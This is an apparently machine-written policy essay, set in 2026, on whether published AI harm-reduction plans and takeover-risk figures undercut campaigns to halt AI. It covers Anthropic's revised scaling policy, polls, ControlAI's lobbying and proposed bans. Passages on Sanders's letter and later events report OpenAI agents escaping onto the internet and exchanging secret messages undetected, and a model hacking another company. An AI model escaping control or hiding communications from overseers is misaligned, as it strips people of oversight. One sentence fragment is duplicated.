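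Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will hold the model back until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless rivals. A later revision made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

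The third version also has a clause on marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that AI companies together are imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, it must publish that reasoning in a report. The report has to compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve it. Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company was no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". His description leaves out the disclosure and approvals, but those requirements govern how Anthropic decides and don't limit the risk itself.

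The new layout of Anthropic's policy resembles what Campos asked for in 2023. He wanted companies to admit that their voluntary policies were not sufficient, to publish separately the measures that would be sufficient, and to promise to follow those measures if everyone else did. Anthropic now does a version of all three. Campos also wanted a numerical limit, which the policy still lacks.

### Karnofsky's defence and the reply

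Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by then and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he attributes the change mainly to design flaws. The goals for the next safety levels would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers, possibly within two years. He saw no way to do that without pausing for years or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could pursue long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline wouldn't arrive.

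The old rules also discouraged honesty, because Anthropic would have to stop if it announced that a model had crossed the next threshold. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This is a serious problem for voluntary strict limits, because the company that sets the limit also judges whether a model has crossed it. A government inspector would feel less of that pressure.

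Karnofsky also no longer expected an alarm to work. Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people build certain weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects models to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a developer can neither show that they are safe nor convince anyone that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone at that point would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money.

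Aysja Johnson, replying to Karnofsky's post, found it misleading to present the change as a natural revision. People had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to stop. Many regarded that promise as the point of the policy, and some had made career decisions based on it. She called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and also thought the new policy was less safe.

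Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Habryka replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. He compared the company's position to that of a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, although it had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

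He also considered that regulators might decide the companies' safety standards were empty talk, or realise that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. Karnofsky thinks both conclusions are mostly true. Another commenter wanted Anthropic to state the second one much more loudly, by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable instead of treating political will as outside its control.

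### Plans or competition?

The dates rule out the simplest version of the halt advocates' claim. The Seoul commitments, the EU code and SB 53 all came before Greenblatt published his 7% and 75% in October 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's new policy in February 2025, eight months before Greenblatt's post. Anthropic adopted it about five months before *AI 2040* appeared, so Kokotajlo's 15% can't have influenced any of the four. Hobbhahn's plan came out a month before Karnofsky began pushing, but it gives no overall risk figure, and Anthropic doesn't cite it or any other harm-reduction plan in the new policy.

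Competition explains the change much better, and it is the reason Anthropic gives, describing its difficulty as a collective action problem. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Even the design flaws Karnofsky describes stem from competition, since a goal that takes years to reach is unachievable only for a company that can't wait. Companies have a motive to blame their rivals, because it sounds better than admitting that they want the revenue, but wanting the revenue would also be a commercial motive.

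The plan writers' way of thinking is harder to rule out as an influence. Karnofsky writes that he wants to reduce risk "on the margin" and to get the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Greenblatt reasons similarly when he asks where another hour of work would help most. Karnofsky didn't need to learn this approach from reading a plan, because he had helped write one of the first. Halt advocates could fairly say that people who think in terms of harm reduction now write the rules at a leading AI company, and that they removed a strict promise when it became inconvenient. Karnofsky would answer that no frontier company was ever going to pause alone for long, and that the promise was distorting the company's safety work in the meantime.

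We can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never had such a policy. It might have faced more pressure for real regulation, as Habryka believes, or it might have done less to make its models safe. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, though Habryka doubts that the protection would delay a serious attacker for long.

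### Worried staff and shared limits

If harm-reduction plans made people comfortable with a large risk, AI company staff should be among the first to show it, since they are the most likely to have read the plans. Their best-known protests came too early to test this. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish staff who raise concerns, and warned of dangers including a loss of control that could end in human extinction.

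Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, was one of the signatories. He later recommended a plan with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and he still thinks humans will probably lose control of AI if companies keep racing. Writing a plan apparently hasn't reconciled him to what the companies are doing, though he is not a typical employee.

If competition weakens strict promises, a limit that binds every company should help, because no company would have to stop alone. In 2023, Campos suggested starting with a promise from each company to adopt strict safety measures if every other large company did, with reliable enforcement and the government's permission under competition law.

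Karnofsky doubts that the race is this sort of coordination problem. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a promise that depends on everyone else making the same promise would never take effect unless governments imposed it.

Christiano thought governments might limit how quickly the computing power used to train leading models grows. Companies could obey such a limit and still make their models more dangerous in ways it didn't capture. Someone would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate at each step, and would face the question Campos asked about "unlikely".

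## Have double-digit risk figures reassured the public and lawmakers, or alarmed them?

Some lawmakers publicly repeat a probability of AI takeover, though they haven't written one into law. Two of the best-known figures are Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly and Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. If the halt advocates' objection is right, such figures should shock people less as they keep hearing them, and support for a halt should stall or fall. The rival prediction is that the figures frighten people and win supporters for a halt. Campaigners who quote Hinton expect this second effect, even if they also fear that a planner's 15% estimate will make the danger feel ordinary.

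### Polls from 2023 to 2026

No pollster seems to have asked similar samples the same question about a pause or a ban every year since 2023, which would be the obvious test. Existing polls differ in wording and sample.

The best early figure comes from the research group Rethink Priorities, which polled 2,444 US adults online on April 14, 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause. It estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed one. The poll partly repeated one by YouGov, which had asked about much the same pause at about the same time and found 58–61% in favor, seven to ten points higher.

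The order of questions can also affect people's answers. YouGov redesigned its question about AI ending humanity partly because an earlier survey had asked about the pause first, which might have made people think more negatively about AI. The new version listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of US adults said AI was moving too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Three weeks earlier, Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, had reported a poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The 14-point gap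 more likely reflects differences in the samples and wording than a change in opinion.

Some polls came closer to asking about a halt. Over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The highest figure is in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The 68% deserves less weight than the AP's 64%. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published it on September 10, a week after the two men announced the bill and almost two weeks before they unveiled it, so voters were judging a pollster's summary. Supporters of a bill often commission polls on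 it, so the sponsor and wording are especially important here.

Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Both results could be accurate, because a person can want AI in general to develop slowly and superintelligence never to arrive. But the results could also reflect crowding out, with people backing a ban when a pollster offers nothing milder and preferring a slowdown when that is an option. The two polls can't show which explanation is right because they asked different questions.

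Transformer, a newsletter that argues for stronger AI laws, ran a poll and found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Polls found 51% support for stopping in 2023 and 68% in 2026, but these figures don't reliably show a rise. The polls asked about different proposals (a research pause and a permanent ban) and surveyed different groups (voters and adults). The 17-point difference is also less than twice the largest gap between the two pollsters in 2023. The polls do suggest that Americans have not become relaxed about AI, but they don't show whether the experts' figures influenced their views. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and a person can want AI to slow down for that reason without having thought about takeover.

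### What people do with an expert's number

Pollsters ask how likely a catastrophe is, or how fast AI should develop, but they rarely if ever ask what chance of catastrophe people would accept. Experiments on messages about AI risk measure fear, estimates of the danger and support for policies, so they can test whether warnings alarm people but not whether they change how much risk people would accept.

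The most relevant study is an informal one, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. In the main round of 500 participants, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The argument from expert opinion, in which participants read that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, was the least effective of the eleven at raising estimates. Even a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, was more effective.

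A commenter suggested that the 5% had acted as an anchor. Participants' estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so 5% was below what most of them already believed. If the commenter is right, Amodei's 25% should raise most people's estimates, and Hinton's 10–20% should raise some and lower others. But only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, and AI Impacts called the survey "small and scrappy", so the ranking could easily be chance.

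People also gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "less than 1%" and "1–5%" than when they typed a number or used a slider. Nathan Young, who helped run the survey, thought the buttons made low answers seem more socially acceptable. The list of options seems to have changed which answers felt reasonable, which is a small version of what halt advocates fear. Here, though, it changed people's estimates of the danger and made them less alarmed.

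Someone who is already very worried may find a 15% risk reassuring. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, surveyed before a talk on AI risk, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend the talk, so its answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks, but halt campaigns probably draw many of their supporters from such audiences. A person who starts at 50% and reads Kokotajlo's 15% learns that a well-known forecaster expects Plan A to leave less than a third of the danger she had feared. She might then stop supporting a halt, even though she is no more willing to accept risk than before.

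Warnings without a figure do seem to alarm people. Neuroscience News describes three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, in which some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. However, participants read only a few headlines in one sitting, while halt advocates worry about the effect of reading many of them over time.

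*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear was a major driver of support for a pause, but support for regulation seemed to depend even more on believing that the regulation would work. A harm-reduction plan explains at length how its measures would work, so if the dissertation is right, publishing one could increase support for regulation. It could also reduce support for a pause, because readers finish the plan less afraid.

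It is also possible that the figures have little effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for getting people to act in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. On this evidence, a campaigner who wants people to call their representatives should talk about employment rather than Hinton's 10–20%, and most of the public may not notice a plan author's 15%.

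### How campaigners and senators use the figures

Campaigners have used experts' figures against AI companies since at least 2023, when ControlAI cited a range of 10–25% to attack the companies' safety policies. On its current campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group opens with a comparison instead of a figure, saying that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war".

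In a statement on X reported by Kashmir Reader, Sanders cited Hinton's 10–20% estimate as he argued that AI threatened far more than jobs and privacy. He also used a warning without a number. After Anthropic employees said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, he replied that "the very people building this technology" were now admitting the danger, and gave this as his reason for proposing a ban, according to Common Dreams. In Britain, BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* linked a similar appeal from members of Parliament to expert warnings of a more than 10% chance of extinction, one of them from an Anthropic employee.

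These politicians responded to the danger by trying to stop it, which fits the rival prediction. But we would expect to hear mostly from politicians like them, because a senator who had decided that 15% was tolerable would have no reason to say so, and would probably just vote against a ban and talk about China.

In his formal documents, Sanders relied on other evidence. In a letter of August 10 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) asked them to pause because their models had escaped control and they had promised to stop in such circumstances. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause, Meta's to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development", and told them to "stand by your words". His office's announcement of the proposed ban, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the same two reasons. It describes more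 than a thousand OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. Neither document mentions Amodei's 25% or any other probability.

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI down if other countries did too, alongside similar remarks by Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

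The letter complicates the halt advocates' account of safety frameworks. Leahy and Gabe complained in 2023 that the frameworks were persuading people there was an acceptable way to continue. Three years later, a senator used the promises in those frameworks as one of his main arguments for a pause, even though Anthropic had dropped its promise six months before he quoted it. A definite commitment to stop gave campaigners something they could accuse a company of breaking, which a residual risk estimate of 15% would not have done.

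### Signatures in Westminster

ControlAI has spent the past two years briefing politicians, and its results are the best available record of how lawmakers react to a blunt account of extinction risk. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and that over 110 UK lawmakers had joined its campaign. It had 125 UK supporters by May 5, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The group had held just over 160 meetings, and it got almost all of them by writing to politicians who didn't know it.

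That is roughly three signatures for every four meetings, which is evidence against the idea that lawmakers are indifferent when they hear about extinction risk. But politicians who agree to a meeting on superintelligence are probably more worried than those who ignore the invitation. The supporters in the Commons, about 46, are also only 7% of its members.

The statement that supporters signed was also fairly mild. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks the government to deliver "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a supporter of Plan A, or even of Plan C, could sign. The stronger request came later. On September 8, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support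 the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Dozens of British lawmakers asked for a ban within months of the earlier campaign for regulation. This fits tlevin's idea of a ratchet better than the idea that mild proposals use up support for strong ones. It is weak evidence, though, because nobody has published how many people signed both requests, and the same organisation was behind both. ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and always meant the earlier statement as a step toward stronger measures. A company that offers modest rules as the final goal might have a different effect.

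The campaign has not persuaded the government, which told reporters the bill was not the right approach. Bills introduced by individual MPs very rarely become law. ControlAI has also advised on a narrower proposal, an amendment that would let ministers shut down UK data centres in an AI emergency.

, an amendment that would let ministers shut down UK data centres in an AI emergency.

### Bills in Congress

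Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that his bill is unlikely to pass Congress. By early December, members of Congress had made three other major proposals short of a ban. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

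| Proposal | Who would test models | How far it could stop development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | The approval requirement applies at release |
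| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy and others) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could block releases, order emergency halts and limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A new federal department | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced AI until rules exist | Little chance of passing |

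An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment in some circumstances, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills and is the only one with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues think its limits on growth and rules on human oversight would together, in effect, let the government ban fully automated AI research.

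None of the three bills would halt AI development, but the SAFE AI Act is much like Plan A in letting it continue at a pace that governments control. An advocate of a halt could see this as the milder policy crowding out the stronger one, with members of Congress settling for a controlled pace three months after a colleague had proposed a ban. The example would be stronger if any of the sponsors had previously supported a ban or seemed likely to. Congress had done little about AI until then, so the new bills look more like a move away from racing than a retreat from a ban.

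People in Washington had another reason to worry about crowding out that autumn. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could close the policy window, "forestalling stronger regulation in future". Within seven weeks, members of Congress had introduced or drafted the two strongest bills so far, so the leak did not immediately close the window. But weak proposals are most likely to crowd out strong ones when legislators have to choose what to pass, and Congress hasn't reached that point.

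California has moved faster. In December, state legislators introduced two bills, SB 27 and SB 11. SB 27 would limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research and could cap how far capabilities advance, while SB 11 would impose a moratorium. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *RTFB* that SB 27 would have been "well outside the Overton window" a year earlier. He supported the bill but said he would not have supported such a bill then.

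### What else changed in 2026

Mowshowitz credited events with moving the window. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces a remarkable shift in the policy debate to that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. The escapes and break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came to light over the summer. Company leaders also began to call for a slowdown. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that by November, a report that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's own development had pushed fears of catastrophe higher than ever.

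*AI 2040* came out in July, the same month the public learned that an OpenAI model had hacked another company. A poll taken before July and repeated afterward could not have separated the plan's effect on opinion from the effect of the hack, which far more people had heard about.

Rising support for restrictions is weak evidence against the halt advocates for the same reason. Suppose the incidents raised support for a halt by 20 percentage points and published plans lowered it by five. Polls would show a rise of 15 points, even though the plans had erased a quarter of the campaign's gains. The trend shows that plans have not prevented lawmakers from proposing strict laws, but it can't rule out such a loss. It is no better evidence that experts' figures alarmed people, since the hacking would have frightened them even if Hinton had never given a number.

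### An experiment with a real plan

Random assignment would deal with these confounders, because every group of participants would have lived through the same year. None of the AI risk experiments described above showed people a safety plan, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that does, though one would be fairly easy to run.

Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would read a neutral text about AI without a plan. The second would read a one-page summary of a plan that includes its residual risk, say 15%. The third would read the same summary without the figure, and the fourth would read the summary with the figure alongside an equally long description of a halt. All participants would then choose between racing, the plan and a halt, give the highest chance of takeover they would accept, and estimate the chance of takeover under each policy.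 Researchers would need to ask for the estimate and the tolerance separately, because a change in either could reduce support for a halt.

Comparing the two groups that read only the summary would isolate the effect of the 15% figure. Comparing the group that saw the figure with the group that saw no plan would show the effect of publishing the plan and figure together. The last group's responses would show whether readers judge a plan differently once they know what a halt would involve.

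The choices would also give *b*/*a* for the break-even formula. Suppose that 40% of people who read no plan choose racing, 20% the plan and 40% a halt, while among those who read the plan the shares are 28%, 36% and 36%. If reading the plan only moved people toward it, 12 percentage points came from racing and 4 from a halt, so *b*/*a* is 4/12, or 0.33. Publishing the plan would then make the world safer on the figures closest to Kokotajlo's estimates, where the threshold is 4, but more dangerous on the pessimist's figures, where it is 0.07.

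The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. When support is near half, a study needs about 3.9/*d*<sup>2</sup> people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between them. Detecting a 15-point fall, like the one in the first nudge experiment, would take about 170 people per group, and detecting a 5-point fall would take about 1,600. Detecting a one-point fall, which could matter to a pessimist, would take about 39,000. Merk and Wagner reached several times that many people on Facebook for their study of geoengineering, so even a study that large is possible.

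The researchers could also vary the plan, since Plan C may affect people differently from *AI 2040*. They could vary the risk figure too, to see whether 40% raises tolerance more than 15% does or frightens people instead. To test whether the danger comes to feel ordinary, they would have to show participants such figures repeatedly over several weeks and then measure their tolerance again.

Lawmakers are much harder to study than the public. A study could start with the 90 congressional offices that ControlAI briefs, giving half of them a plan along with the usual briefing. But with 45 offices in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more.
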